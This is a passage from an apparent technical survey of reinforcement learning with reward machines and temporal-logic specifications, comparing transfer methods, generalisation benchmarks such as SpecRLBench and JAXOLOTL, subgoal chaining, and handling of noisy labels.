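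Both methods use one teacher. *LANTERN* (Alinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several teachers, whose goals may differ from the student's. A language model writes an automaton for the new task and describes each state in words. The method compares these descriptions with those of the teachers' states and gives the most similar states the most weight. It improved sample efficiency by 40–60% over the alternatives. However, the generated automaton can include requirements that are not in the instruction. In one example, the instruction is to collect a key and a shield before opening a chest, but the automaton requires the key first, so an agent that finds the shield first makes no progress in the automaton.

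### Giving the agent its next transition

*Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (Azran, Danesh and colleagues, 2023) transfers a policy network instead of a table of values. Its method, C-PREP, covers tasks that share states and actions but differ in rewards or layout. Each task has its own reward machine, and all the machines use the same propositions.

Before the agent acts, C-PREP finds the best path through the machine. At every step, it gives the network the label of the next transition on that path. In the running example, this input is "green" in q₀ and "blue" in q₁. If the new task is "blue, then green", the machine is different, but the network has already trained on both inputs. The agent also receives extra reward for moving along the path. Unlike the zero-shot methods, C-PREP includes some further training on the new tasks.

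Azran and colleagues tested it on 6 × 6 grids with a reward only for completing the task. The table shows two of their seven settings. In one, the agent must deliver passengers whose locations and destinations have changed, and in the other it must visit locations in a new order. "Training needed" is the share of training on the new tasks the agent needed to reach a given score, averaged over different scores. "Benefit" compares its rewards with those of an agent that started from scratch, and a negative number means negative transfer. "First score" is the score before any training on the new tasks.

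| What the agent receives | Passengers: training needed | Passengers: benefit | New order: training needed | New order: first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 97% | −1.00 | 98% | 0.00 |
| Description, machine rewards | 95% | −0.99 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Description, machine rewards, last label | 38% | −0.14 | 98% | 0.00 |
| Description, C-PREP | 22% | 0.14 | 33% | 0.14 |
| C-PREP only | 88% | −0.05 | 23% | 0.75 |

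In tasks with passengers, knowing the last label is enough to remove most of the negative transfer. In the new-order tasks, the last label does not help, but the next label does because it specifies what the agent should do rather than what it has just done. C-PREP with a task description was the only version that showed a benefit in all seven settings, although each result comes from only five runs.

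The bottom row shows that the results depend on how detailed the machine is. In the new-order tasks, every task has a different machine, and the agent did better without a separate description. In the passenger tasks, the machines distinguish only about 6% of the tasks, so an agent without a description often cannot tell where the passengers are. Azran and colleagues conclude that C-PREP cannot make up for information missing from both inputs. C-PREP also plans on the machine alone, so it can recommend a path that has few arrows but requires a long walk, as static transfer can.

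### Transfer between related formulas

Automaton distillation requires identical automata, but *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) allows the regions and time limits to differ between tasks. It uses metric interval temporal logic, which adds time intervals to operators like "eventually" and "always". In the first source task, a robot must stay in a green region for at least 4 time units and then reach a yellow region within 40. In the target task, the regions are in different places and the robot must stay in green for 5.

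Xu and Topcu infer both formulas, which the robot does not know, from examples of successful and unsuccessful behaviour, then check whether they have the same temporal operators in the same arrangement. The target formula may also consist of several formulas of that form joined by "or". If the formulas match, the method builds a timed automaton (an automaton with clocks) for each and copies the Q-values from the source to the target. Each target state gets the source value from the same stage, with the closest clock readings and the most similar position relative to the relevant region. For example, a cell two steps left of the centre of the new green region gets the value of a cell two steps left of the centre of the old one.

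This is much more detailed than one number per arrow because it preserves directions and distances, but it requires identical actions and a useful notion of relative position. A wall beside the new region could make the copied value wrong, although further learning can correct it.

The table gives the average number of episodes to reach the optimal policy in the first target task.

| What the robot uses | Episodes |
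|---|---|
| Its last five states | 834,590 |
| The inferred formula | 13,850 |
| The inferred formula and transferred Q-values | 2,220 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the formula, which reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 60. Transferring the Q-values reduces it by another factor of six. But collecting the data to infer the formula took 10,000 episodes, and the last row can't include them because its total is below 10,000. Adding these episodes to both rows gives about 24,000 episodes without transferred Q-values and 12,000 with them.

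In a second pair of tasks, the robot had to keep returning to a blue region, first on a 5 × 5 grid and then on a 7 × 7 grid with two blue regions. With transferred values, it first exceeded a total reward of 1,000 after 610 episodes, compared with 1,540 without them, but both versions took about 6,000 episodes to reach the optimal policy. Without the formula, the robot did not reach the optimal policy in two million episodes.

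The method depends on the quality of the inferred formula. When Xu and Topcu removed the part of their inference that favours more specific formulas, the first target formula described a yellow region that was too large. Learning with this formula at first did better than learning with the five-state history, but it did not reach the optimum in two million episodes. They acknowledge that early data may give incomplete or biased formulas, especially for complicated tasks. Their similarity test returns only yes or no, so it gives no estimate of how much benefit to expect from a near match.

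### One machine for any number of objects

An automaton with a separate proposition for each object has to change when the number of objects changes. If an agent must visit every yellow checkpoint in any order, the automaton has to record which ones the agent has visited, which means four possible sets for two checkpoints and 64 for six. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses first-order logic, which can refer to "all yellow checkpoints" without listing them. A single transition with this condition replaces all the intermediate states, so the same automaton works for two checkpoints or six.

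The agent still needs to remember which checkpoints it has visited, so FORM adds one true-or-false value per checkpoint to the policy's input. The machine stays small as checkpoints are added, but the policy's task gets harder.

FORM learns the machine from the agent's experience, and smaller machines are easier to find. For the task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then go to the goal", the final learning step took 1.0 second, compared with 16.3 seconds for an ordinary reward machine. For a longer task, this step took 12.8 seconds, while the ordinary method exceeded its one-hour limit. When both machines had the same number of states, the times were almost equal, at 0.5 and 0.6 seconds.

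Ardon and colleagues then transferred the machine from a task with two yellow checkpoints to tasks with four and six. FORM trains a separate policy for each machine state, so they could keep the policy for going to the goal and retrain only the one for visiting the checkpoints, starting from its old weights. This greatly sped up learning on both tasks. Retraining both policies gave a decent improvement with four checkpoints but only a marginal one with six, so the larger benefit depends on knowing which policies still work. A single policy for the whole machine failed to solve the new tasks after transfer, even though the machine was still correct.

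## Whether policies cope with longer and unfamiliar specifications

The parts of a formula keep their meaning in every combination, so logic can already interpret any new formula over known propositions. Researchers dispute how far this helps a neural network, which learns a mapping from numbers to actions. Training doesn't force that mapping to treat "not" or "until" the same way in every formula. Kuo and colleagues saw this when their agents succeeded on 90% of short new formulas but only 39% of the longest ones. If the language alone were enough for generalisation, agents given the same formulas should handle new ones about equally well, however their networks process them.

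### Whether the agent follows the instruction at all

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on single-step tasks in two grid worlds and tested them on instructions about other objects. Their language is a small fragment of LTL over finite traces, with sequences, choices and a special kind of negation, in which "not grass" means that the agent should get some object other than grass. The "not" in ¬yellow U green instead means that the agent must avoid yellow until it reaches green.

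A high reward doesn't prove that an agent understands such an instruction, because an agent that walks quickly to every object will beat a random one even if it ignores the instruction. León and colleagues therefore built test maps with two objects, one giving a reward of 1 and the other −1. A reliable instruction points to the rewarding object and a deceptive one to the penalised object. Training instructions were always reliable, so an agent that follows instructions should get a much higher reward with reliable ones than with deceptive ones, while an agent that ignores them gets the same reward with both. León and colleagues consider it good evidence of generalisation if the reward with reliable instructions is at least twice the reward with deceptive ones.

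The networks compared differed in their convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. The table gives results for negated instructions in a Minecraft-like world, where a random agent scores 1.

| Convolutional layers | 6 training objects: reliable | 6: deceptive | 20 training objects: reliable | 20: deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Atari network | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
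| ResNet | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Matched to the grid | 2.20 | 0.44 | 4.40 | 0.14 |
| Matched, with random fixed weights | 2.23 | 1.04 | 2.25 | 0.94 |

Each tile in this world is 9 pixels wide. The matched network has two layers of 3 × 3 filters that move three pixels at a time, so its output has one position per tile. The Atari network's filters are 8 pixels wide and move four at a time, so they cut across tile borders. All the networks did similarly well on the training instructions, but when trained on six objects, only the matched ones followed new negated instructions.

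On ordinary maps with new objects, after training on six objects, the Atari network averaged a reward of 2.87 and the matched network 1.8, so reward alone would have favoured the wrong network. The matched network also passed the negation test when León and colleagues left its convolutional layers at random values and trained only the rest. In a 2022 workshop version of the paper, they conclude that choosing suitable convolutional layers can matter more than training them.

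An earlier study of English instructions by Hill and colleagues suggested that agents need about 100 different instructions to generalise negation, but the matched network needed six. The ResNet barely beat a random agent in Hill and colleagues' study after 40 negated instructions, but passed the later test with 20 objects. León and colleagues attribute this difference to using a separate validation set to choose which version of the trained network to keep.

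More variety in training can partly make up for a poorly matched network architecture. In the second grid world, MiniGrid, the agent receives the instruction as text through a separate input. A mismatched ResNet trained on six objects scored 3.02 with reliable negated instructions and 2.97 with deceptive ones. With 20 objects, the scores were 5.05 and 0.20. This was an easier test because the agents had already practised positive instructions, such as "get the grey ball", for every object, and only the combination with "not" was new.

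León and colleagues also gave the agents five longer instructions. One was to get either wood and then grass or iron and then an axe, then use a workbench, and finally use something other than a toolshed. With 20 training objects, the matched network scored 7.45 and the Atari network 2.99. But a symbolic program split each instruction into single steps, so the network never had to process a long one.

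These experiments are good evidence that a formal language isn't enough to make agents follow instructions, since some agents followed them and others ignored them despite having the same language and training tasks. The experiments are weaker evidence for matching the filters as a solution, because that requires a regular grid with a known tile size, which a camera image doesn't have, and because scores varied widely over the five training runs.

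### Five visits instead of two or three

In SpecRLBench, from April 2026, Guo and colleagues tested five methods on formulas with more operators. LTL2Action encodes the remaining formula, RAD-embeddings encodes the automaton, and DeepLTL encodes a list of subgoals, while GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL pursue one subgoal at a time. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 15 million steps each, and ran 100 trajectories per seed. They used the methods' official code but gave them all policy networks of the same size.

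The finite tasks fall into familiar formulas, drawn from the training distribution, and unfamiliar ones. In ZoneEnv, both groups use the same four colours and operators but differ mainly in length. Each familiar formula takes two or three visits to zones, while each unfamiliar one takes five. One unfamiliar formula requires the robot to visit blue, green, magenta, yellow and blue again, and to avoid certain colours on three of the five legs.

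Some decline is unavoidable on longer tasks. An agent that completes each visit with probability 0.9 will finish 81% of two-visit tasks but only 59% of five-visit tasks, even if it understands both equally well. The familiar formulas average 2.6 visits, so a rough estimate of the success rate to expect from length alone is

(success on familiar formulas)^(5/2.6).

The table compares this estimate with the measured results in ZoneEnv.

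| Method | Familiar formulas | Expected from length alone | Unfamiliar formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 72% | 71% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 73% | 63% |
| LTL2Action | 58% | 35% | 4% |

DeepLTL's success rate falls by 13 percentage points, which is about what an agent with its error rate should lose on tasks this long. The same kind of estimate also fits DeepLTL's results in LetterWorld (70% estimated, 70% measured by Guo and colleagues) and on the robot arm (96% estimated, 95% measured). LTL2Action does far worse than its estimate in all three environments, with success rates of 1%, 4% and 0% on unfamiliar formulas. RAD-embeddings also falls short of its estimate in all three, most clearly on the arm, where it achieved 75% against an estimated 92%.

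Slow movement may explain some of the remaining shortfall. ZoneEnv limits episodes to 1,000 steps. On unfamiliar formulas, successful episodes averaged more than 700 steps for RAD-embeddings and GCRL-LTL, compared with 565 for DeepLTL and 499 for GenZ-LTL. The share of episodes that ended with neither success nor a violation rose from 2% to 16% for RAD-embeddings and from 6% to 26% for GCRL-LTL. LTL2Action has a more basic problem, as its violation rate rose from 21% to 40%.

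GenZ-LTL's network only ever receives single subgoals of a kind it has practised, so the method's 96% doesn't show that the network can interpret a longer formula. This result is the strongest argument for letting an algorithm handle the formula's structure. Guo and colleagues conclude more generally that methods need representations of specifications that still work outside the training distribution.

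### More choices, endless tasks and several robots

Guo and colleagues also varied length and choice separately in LetterWorld. When each subgoal was a single letter, the success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell as the chain grew from two letters to ten. They also replaced single letters with alternatives, such as "a or b". This makes the task easier, because the agent can go to whichever letter is closer, and agents often needed fewer steps per subgoal. Yet the success rates of LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to fall. The unfamiliar form of the task probably explains this, since navigation had not become harder.

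Alternatives have the opposite effect in the avoidance part of a formula, because "avoid a or b" forbids more cells than "avoid a". Success fell for every method as the number of alternatives to avoid grew, including GenZ-LTL, which kept the lowest violation rate.

Most methods broke the rules much more often on endless tasks than on finite ones. The table gives the share of ZoneEnv episodes with a violation.

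| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar finite formulas | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| Recurrence | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Persistence | 23% | 17% | 4% |

Guo and colleagues point out that GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to decide when an action is too dangerous, and that the right threshold may differ between formulas, whereas GenZ-LTL learns the safety constraint directly. Longer episodes probably contribute too, because even a small risk per step adds up. DeepLTL finished a familiar finite task in about 270 steps on average, but in the persistence tasks it averaged about 7,000 visits to accepting states, so those episodes must have lasted thousands of steps.

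A formula can also be unfamiliar because it involves more than one robot. Guo and colleagues took policies trained on a single robot and ran them on multiple robots in a shared arena, where a central program tracked the automaton and assigned each robot its part. When the robots had separate tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded 80% of the time and DeepLTL 63%. When the robots had to be in particular zones at the same moment, the rates were 69% and 51%. None of these methods lets robots wait for each other or communicate, and Guo and colleagues note that some cooperative formulas require this.

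### Six methods in one codebase

Jackermeier and colleagues object that SpecRLBench relies on official code, which can differ in many details besides the method. To avoid this problem, they wrote JAXOLOTL (September 2026), which reimplements six methods with shared training and evaluation code that runs entirely on a graphics processor. Training ten seeds of DeepLTL in ZoneEnv takes 8.2 minutes instead of 14 hours, which makes larger experiments practical. In ZoneEnv, the new versions' success rates are within 1.1 percentage points of the reference results.

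The main comparison uses ten finite formulas per environment, some from earlier papers and some new, with ten seeds and 512 episodes for each formula. Jackermeier and colleagues average over all the formulas instead of taking a median, so that failures on the hardest tasks affect the result. The table shows average success rates, with a dash where a method doesn't apply.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
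|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observations | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | – |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |

The arm results show that turning a long formula into short subgoals is not enough if the policy can't identify which of eight coloured spheres a subgoal refers to. The two versions of GenZ-LTL differ only in their observations, yet success drops from 100% to 45% without the hand-designed reduction. StructLTL reaches 94% with full observations, even though its policy also has to process the later subgoals.

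The number of colours may also explain why DeepLTL does so much worse on the arm here than in SpecRLBench, where the arm environment had four colours and DeepLTL completed 98% of familiar tasks and 95% of unfamiliar ones. The weaker arm results are also unstable, with 95% confidence intervals of ±17 percentage points for DeepLTL and ±22 for GenZ-LTL with full observations, compared with less than ±1 for StructLTL.

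In LetterWorld, the form of a formula can matter more than its length. LTL2Action completed a chain of eight letters 90% of the time, but a chain of four only 2% of the time when the formula added G ¬(k ∨ l), "never touch k or l". The agent can avoid letters to some extent, since it succeeded 52% of the time on a three-letter chain that used "until" to forbid one letter at each step. Its training formulas come from templates for reaching letters in order and for reaching one while avoiding another, so it probably had little or no practice with G, the "always" operator.

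GenZ-LTL completed the chain with G ¬(k ∨ l) almost every time, and DeepLTL completed it 73% of the time. Both start from an automaton, in which "always not k" and "not k until b" each put k on the list of things to avoid. LTL2Action's network has to learn from examples that both formulas require avoiding k.

DeepLTL completed the eight-letter chain in nearly every episode, although SpecRLBench found that its success fell on long chains in the same environment. The two benchmarks use different code and training times (20 million steps in JAXOLOTL's LetterWorld and 15 million in SpecRLBench's), so the drop may not be inherent to the method.

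Results on endless tasks also differ between the benchmarks. In JAXOLOTL, GenZ-LTL with reduced observations completes the most recurrence cycles in every environment where it applies. On persistence tasks in ZoneEnv, StructLTL averages 573 accepting cycles, DeepLTL 540, SemLTL 533, GenZ-LTL 492 and GCRL-LTL 30. The first three let the policy learn when to commit to staying in a zone. Their lead over GenZ-LTL is small compared with the uncertainty, but in SpecRLBench GenZ-LTL was ahead of DeepLTL on persistence tasks.

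Neither group is neutral. The four researchers who built SpecRLBench also built GenZ-LTL, which leads in it. Jackermeier, Abate and Jacques Cloete, who built JAXOLOTL, all worked on StructLTL, and the first two also built DeepLTL and worked on SemLTL. GenZ-LTL's high scores in JAXOLOTL are especially convincing because developers of competing methods reported them. StructLTL's lead among methods with full observations on the arm and in Warehouse has no such outside support, because SpecRLBench doesn't include StructLTL.

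### Families of tasks that follow a pattern

All these tests recombine known propositions. Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, consider tasks whose propositions also change, but in a regular way. In their main example, a two-jointed arm moves a tower of eight blocks to another place, one block at a time, so a taller tower makes a longer task. Each move has the same structure, "put the block on the new tower, then return for the next one", but the heights differ, so the arm needs different joint movements.

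Their method, GenRL, learns how the policy should change from one move to the next. If w is a weight in the policy network for one move, the corresponding weight for the next move is

κ₁ · w + κ₀,

where every weight has its own κ₁ and κ₀. With κ₁ = 1.1 and κ₀ = 0, for example, a weight of 0.50 for the first block becomes 0.55 for the second and 0.605 for the third. GenRL trains these numbers so that the resulting policies work on all the training moves, then applies the same rule again to get policies for moves it has never practised.

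Subramanian and colleagues trained on the top four blocks and tested on the bottom four. GenRL moved all of them in every version of the task, including stacking on the opposite side and dropping the blocks into a box. None of the methods that use one policy for every move did so. In a simpler test, where a point had to reach a fixed goal from starting positions progressively farther to the right, GenRL solved ten new cases and the best single policy solved three. But when the goal moved along with the start, so that nearly the same movement worked each time, a single policy solved eight new cases and GenRL solved four.

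The right policy sometimes changes abruptly. In another task, the agent has to pass through one of two intermediate regions, and the better choice switches as the starting position moves to the right. GenRL learns a separate rule for each route and a condition for choosing between them, here whether the task's number in the series is at most 4.

This kind of generalisation can extend to propositions that were absent from training, which the benchmark methods mostly don't attempt. However, someone has to supply the rule that turns one task's propositions into the next one's. Subramanian and colleagues report that scaling to larger state and action spaces remains difficult, and they offer no theoretical guarantee that the pattern will continue to hold. Each trained generator covers a single family, so one that has learned to move towers can't carry out an arbitrary new formula.

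## Whether the agent must plan beyond its next subgoal

Researchers who favour subgoal methods and those who favour whole-task methods disagree mainly about how much it matters that a subgoal policy isn't conditioned on what comes after its subgoal. Abate and colleagues favour whole-task methods but concede that splitting a task up makes it easier to generalise, because the agent can recombine skills it already has.

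A short-sighted choice may only lengthen the route, as when the parent drove to the nearer school and took the longer way home. It is more serious when the agent cannot undo it.

### Two one-way belts

Abate and colleagues tested whether the agent must plan beyond its next subgoal in a grid world with two rooms, which the agent can enter only by one-way conveyor belts. Each room contains a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. The task is either "parcel, then hammer" or "parcel, then wrench", so the agent has to choose a room while its subgoal is still the parcel.

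For JAXOLOTL, Jackermeier and colleagues simplified this world and lengthened the tasks to k subgoals. The agent chooses a belt with its first move and cannot leave it. Both belts offer the first k − 1 subgoals in the same order. The last subgoal is a or b with equal probability, and each belt leads to only one of them. With k = 3, the task is F (p₁ ∧ F (p₂ ∧ F a)) or F (p₁ ∧ F (p₂ ∧ F b)).

In both cases, a subgoal policy receives only its position and "reach p₁". If it takes the belt to a with probability x, its overall chance of success is

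½ · x + ½ · (1 − x) = ½,

whatever x is, so more training cannot help. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL indeed dropped to 50% as soon as k exceeded 1. GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a complete path before acting, but this automaton has only one path, and the policy still receives only its first subgoal. Adding the second subgoal to the input would not help either when k is 3 or more, because that subgoal is p₂ in both tasks.

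The methods whose policies receive the whole task generally kept high success rates up to k = 32, so these policies can use a detail at the far end of a long task. The result is weaker evidence that they can plan 32 steps ahead, because only the first move matters and an agent that guesses it earns the reward in half of its training episodes.

### Green zones that disappear

The paper that introduced StructLTL has a version of ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode once the robot enters a purple one. A robot that needs both colours must therefore visit green first. JAXOLOTL includes this world too, with these average success rates on ten finite tasks:

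| Method | What the policy receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | List of subgoals | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | List of subgoals | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | Current subgoal | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | Features of the remaining task | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | Current subgoal | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | Remaining formula | 44.2% |

In five of the ten tasks, purple is a permitted next subgoal while the robot still needs green. In the StructLTL paper, Jackermeier and colleagues ran a separate experiment on four tasks of this kind. A robot that cannot look ahead has no reason to prefer one colour over another unless one is easier to reach, and the layouts are random. If it is equally likely to pick purple or the alternative, its chance of success halves with every such choice. The table compares this estimate with the measured success rates.

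| Task | Choices | Coin toss | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and green, in either order | 1 | 50% | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| Purple or red, then green | 1 | 50% | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| Yellow (before any red), then green; purple at any time | 2 | 25% | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| Red, then yellow, then green (no red between the last two); purple at any time | 3 | 12.5% | 13% | 47% | 81% |

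GenZ-LTL does almost exactly as well as a coin toss. If it completes 96% of the five tasks without such a choice, as it did in the StructLTL paper, the same reasoning gives an estimated success rate of about 69% on JAXOLOTL's ten tasks. The measured rate was 70.0%, so nearly all of its failures in this world seem to come from visiting purple too early. DeepLTL usually avoids this mistake, but its results are less certain, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±23 percentage points on the last three tasks.

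A robot can also lose the green zones by accident. With reduced observations, a GenZ-LTL policy heading for green receives no readings for purple unless the subgoal forbids purple, so it may drive through a purple zone. This seems to have little effect on its scores. Of the five tasks without a risky choice, GenZ-LTL scored lowest on the two that require green, at 92% and 93%, but StructLTL scored only one point higher on each.

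GenZ-LTL and StructLTL differ in other ways besides how far ahead they look, so Jackermeier and colleagues also trained a version of StructLTL that receives only the first subgoal in the list. This version learned quickly at first, then levelled off below the full version. This is the most direct evidence that the later subgoals themselves help, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

GCRL-LTL compares complete paths, so it could in principle choose the path that visits green before purple. The estimates it uses for planning may explain why it does not do better. It bases its estimate of how easily the robot can go from purple to green on states the robot passed through on its way to purple, and the green zones still exist in nearly all of those states.

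### Why seeing the whole task is not enough

SemLTL's policy receives information about the whole remaining task, yet it scores about the same as the two subgoal methods. The formula requires the robot to visit green and purple, but it doesn't specify that purple removes green. The policy has to learn this from experience and connect it to the right features of the task. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that giving a policy the full task does not ensure far-sighted behaviour. However, some of SemLTL's failures may have causes other than short-sightedness, since it also fails some tasks in the ordinary ZoneEnv.

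The choice of features also matters. In the world with the hammer and the wrench, SemLTL quickly found the best policy, but a version without the feature for propositions that matter later stayed at 50%. The other features mainly describe what each label would change immediately. Before the agent has the parcel, neither the hammer nor the wrench changes anything, so the agent cannot use these features to tell the two tasks apart.

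Even a policy with all the necessary information may fail to learn. JAXOLOTL also includes the original conveyor world, with longer tasks. The agent must find the belts, then search the room for all k subgoals in order, and it earns a reward only at the end. Every whole-task method got much worse as k increased. Some training runs reached 100%, others always entered the same room, and the rest never learned to earn any reward. Runs generally shifted from the first outcome to the second and then to the third as k increased. An average of 50% could mean that every run always enters the same room, or that half the runs reach 100% and the other half never earn a reward.

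Jackermeier and colleagues tried a curriculum that started with easier tasks, but it didn't help, because many runs failed to learn to reach even a single target. A subgoal method avoids the long wait for a reward by rewarding each subgoal, but it would still succeed only half the time in this world, because the first subgoal is the same in both tasks.

### When chaining subgoals is safe

Jackermeier and colleagues give the example of an agent that must achieve a and then b. If it achieves a by entering a room that locks behind it, b may become impossible. Chaining subgoals is safe if this can never happen, that is, if every way of finishing one subgoal leaves the next one achievable. Let Eᵢ be the set of states in which the agent may finish subgoal i, and Wᵢ₊₁ the set of states from which it can achieve subgoal i + 1. The condition is

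Eᵢ ⊆ Wᵢ₊₁ for every subgoal i except the last.

If the agent can achieve the first subgoal, it can then achieve the second, however it finished the first, and so on to the end of the list. The states must include everything that affects later subgoals, such as whether the green zones still exist. If the automaton offers a choice of subgoals, at least one path to acceptance must remain achievable after any choice the agent makes. The proof for skill machines relies on a stronger version of this condition.

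On the conveyor belts, the condition fails only at the last link, because an agent on the wrong belt can finish subgoal k − 1 but not subgoal k. The agent makes the mistake much earlier, at its first move, so an agent that checks only whether the next subgoal is still achievable would notice the problem too late.

The standard test worlds largely rule out such dead ends by design. JAXOLOTL's LetterWorld only uses layouts in which the agent can reach every cell without crossing a letter. In ZoneEnv, the zones have a radius of 0.4 metres and their centres are at least 1.1 metres apart, so there is a gap of at least 0.3 metres between any two. GenZ-LTL's near-perfect scores in these worlds are good evidence that short-sightedness does little harm when subgoals don't interfere with each other, but they cannot show how often subgoals interfere in real tasks.

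The condition guarantees that the agent can finish, but not that it takes the shortest route. In practice, the benefit of GenZ-LTL's reduced observations can outweigh this drawback. When the robot had to keep visiting red, green and yellow in the StructLTL experiments, GenZ-LTL completed 4.4 cycles on average and StructLTL 3.1. In another task, the robot had to keep visiting green and red, and also once visit either red or purple and then yellow. An agent that considers only its next subgoal might go to purple, which is unnecessary because it has to visit red anyway. On this task StructLTL completed 4.6 cycles and GenZ-LTL 4.1.

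### Training skills to finish well

If an environment does not meet the condition, training can sometimes change how skills end so that the next one remains possible. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, train a separate policy for each subtask, with the aim that the policies work in any order. They treat training as a game against an adversary. Whenever the agent finishes a subtask, the adversary picks the next one and tries to make the agent do as badly as possible. The value of finishing a subtask in state s is therefore

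min V(s, σ′),

where the minimum runs over the possible next subtasks σ′. (If the environment changes coordinates between subtasks, s is the state after that change.)

Suppose a racing car can finish a left turn in either of two positions. From the first, the next subtask is worth 0.95 if the track goes straight and 0.4 if it turns right. From the second, it is worth 0.65 and 0.6. The first position has the higher average, but the second has the better worst case, so the car learns to finish there, and its policy does not need the next segment as an input.

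One of the two test environments simulates a small racing car that steers by laser distance readings. Its subtasks are five kinds of track segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. A car trained only to reach the end of each segment may arrive close to a wall and facing it. In the other environment, a robot moves through a series of identical rooms with exits on the left, right and top. If it leaves through the left half of an exit, the right exit of the next room is hard to reach.

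Jothimurugan and colleagues tested sequences of up to 25 track segments and up to five rooms. They chose each subtask either at random or by searching for the hardest sequence. Their methods outperformed four alternatives in both environments. One alternative trained each skill only to finish its own subtask, from hand-picked starting states. Another also trained each skill from the states in which other skills had ended. Both failed on long sequences, which suggests that each skill has to avoid ending in states that are bad for the next one, because practising from those states is not enough.

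In another test in the rooms, the researchers chose the next subtask at random during training but still used the worst-case value as the learning target. The robot learned good skills but needed more experience, so the worst-case target may matter more than practising the hardest sequences. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best worst-case policy when there are finitely many states and actions, but the proof doesn't cover the neural networks used in these experiments.

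Worst-case training would not solve the conveyor test. The worst-case last subgoal is unreachable on either belt, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them. In the purple-zone world, a "reach red" skill trained this way would learn to drive around purple, because green might come next. It would make this detour even when green is not part of the task. A "reach purple" skill could not save the green zones, so the agent would still need to plan the order of its visits.

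## Where the symbols come from and whether new ones can be added

Nearly all the results so far rely on known propositions and an error-free labelling function. Jackermeier and colleagues list this as a limitation of all six methods in their benchmark. A sceptic can therefore object that the logic transfers so easily only because somebody else has already solved the hard problem of recognising when each proposition is true. A labelling function that recognises "the robot is in the green zone" in every layout already generalises across layouts, and outside a simulator somebody has to build it.

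The automaton uses labels to detect when the robot has reached green, so wrong labels cause detection errors. The policy must also recognise green in its own observations to go there, even when the labelling function is perfect. Adding propositions mostly makes this recognition harder.

### What one wrong label does

Suppose a robot is carrying out the running example, ¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue)), and a reflection makes its detector report green for one step.

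| Step | Zone the robot is in | Reported label | Correct automaton state | Tracked automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | q₀ | q₀ |
| 1 | none | green | q₀ | q₁ |
| 2 | none | none | q₀ | q₁ |
| 3 | blue | blue | q₀ | q₂ |

After the one wrong label, the tracked state stays wrong even if every later label is correct, because no arrow leads from q₁ back to q₀. At step 2 the policy pursues blue, and at step 3 the agent earns a reward of 1 without having visited green. A false report of yellow would be just as permanent, since it moves the automaton to the failure state q₃. Missing green for one step does less harm, because the agent can stay in the green zone until the detector reports it.

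Rare errors also accumulate over many steps. If the detector has an independent 1% chance of falsely reporting green at each step outside the zones, the chance of at least one false report in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Whole-task methods have the same weakness. The false report turns the remaining formula into ¬yellow U blue, so a policy that takes the formula as input also skips green. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* that grounding errors pass into the progressed formula in this way.

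### Acting on uncertain labels

An agent can allow for errors by tracking how likely each automaton state is. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines. The agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. But most cells have no coffee, so when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is right is only

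(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

If the agent was almost certainly in the machine's first state before this report, it now gives that state a probability of 0.35 and the next one 0.65. In general, it updates its belief b over machine states by

b′(u′) = Σ P(label) · b(u),

where the sum runs over all combinations of a state u and a label that lead to u′. The policy receives these probabilities instead of a single machine state, so it can learn, for example, to check again before moving on.

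Andrew Li and colleagues compared this approach with several others in 2022 and 2024. The simplest accepts any label with a probability above 0.5. Another uses a recurrent policy that relies on its memory instead of the labels. A third trains a recurrent network to estimate the machine state, but it needs perfect labels during training.

The belief update treats every report as new evidence, a flaw that such a network can avoid. In the coffee example, if the agent stays in the same cell and the sensor repeats its report twice, the belief in the second state rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. But if the reports share a cause, such as a reflection, the agent has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found that it made little difference in their experiments.

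### Learning the machine from noisy labels

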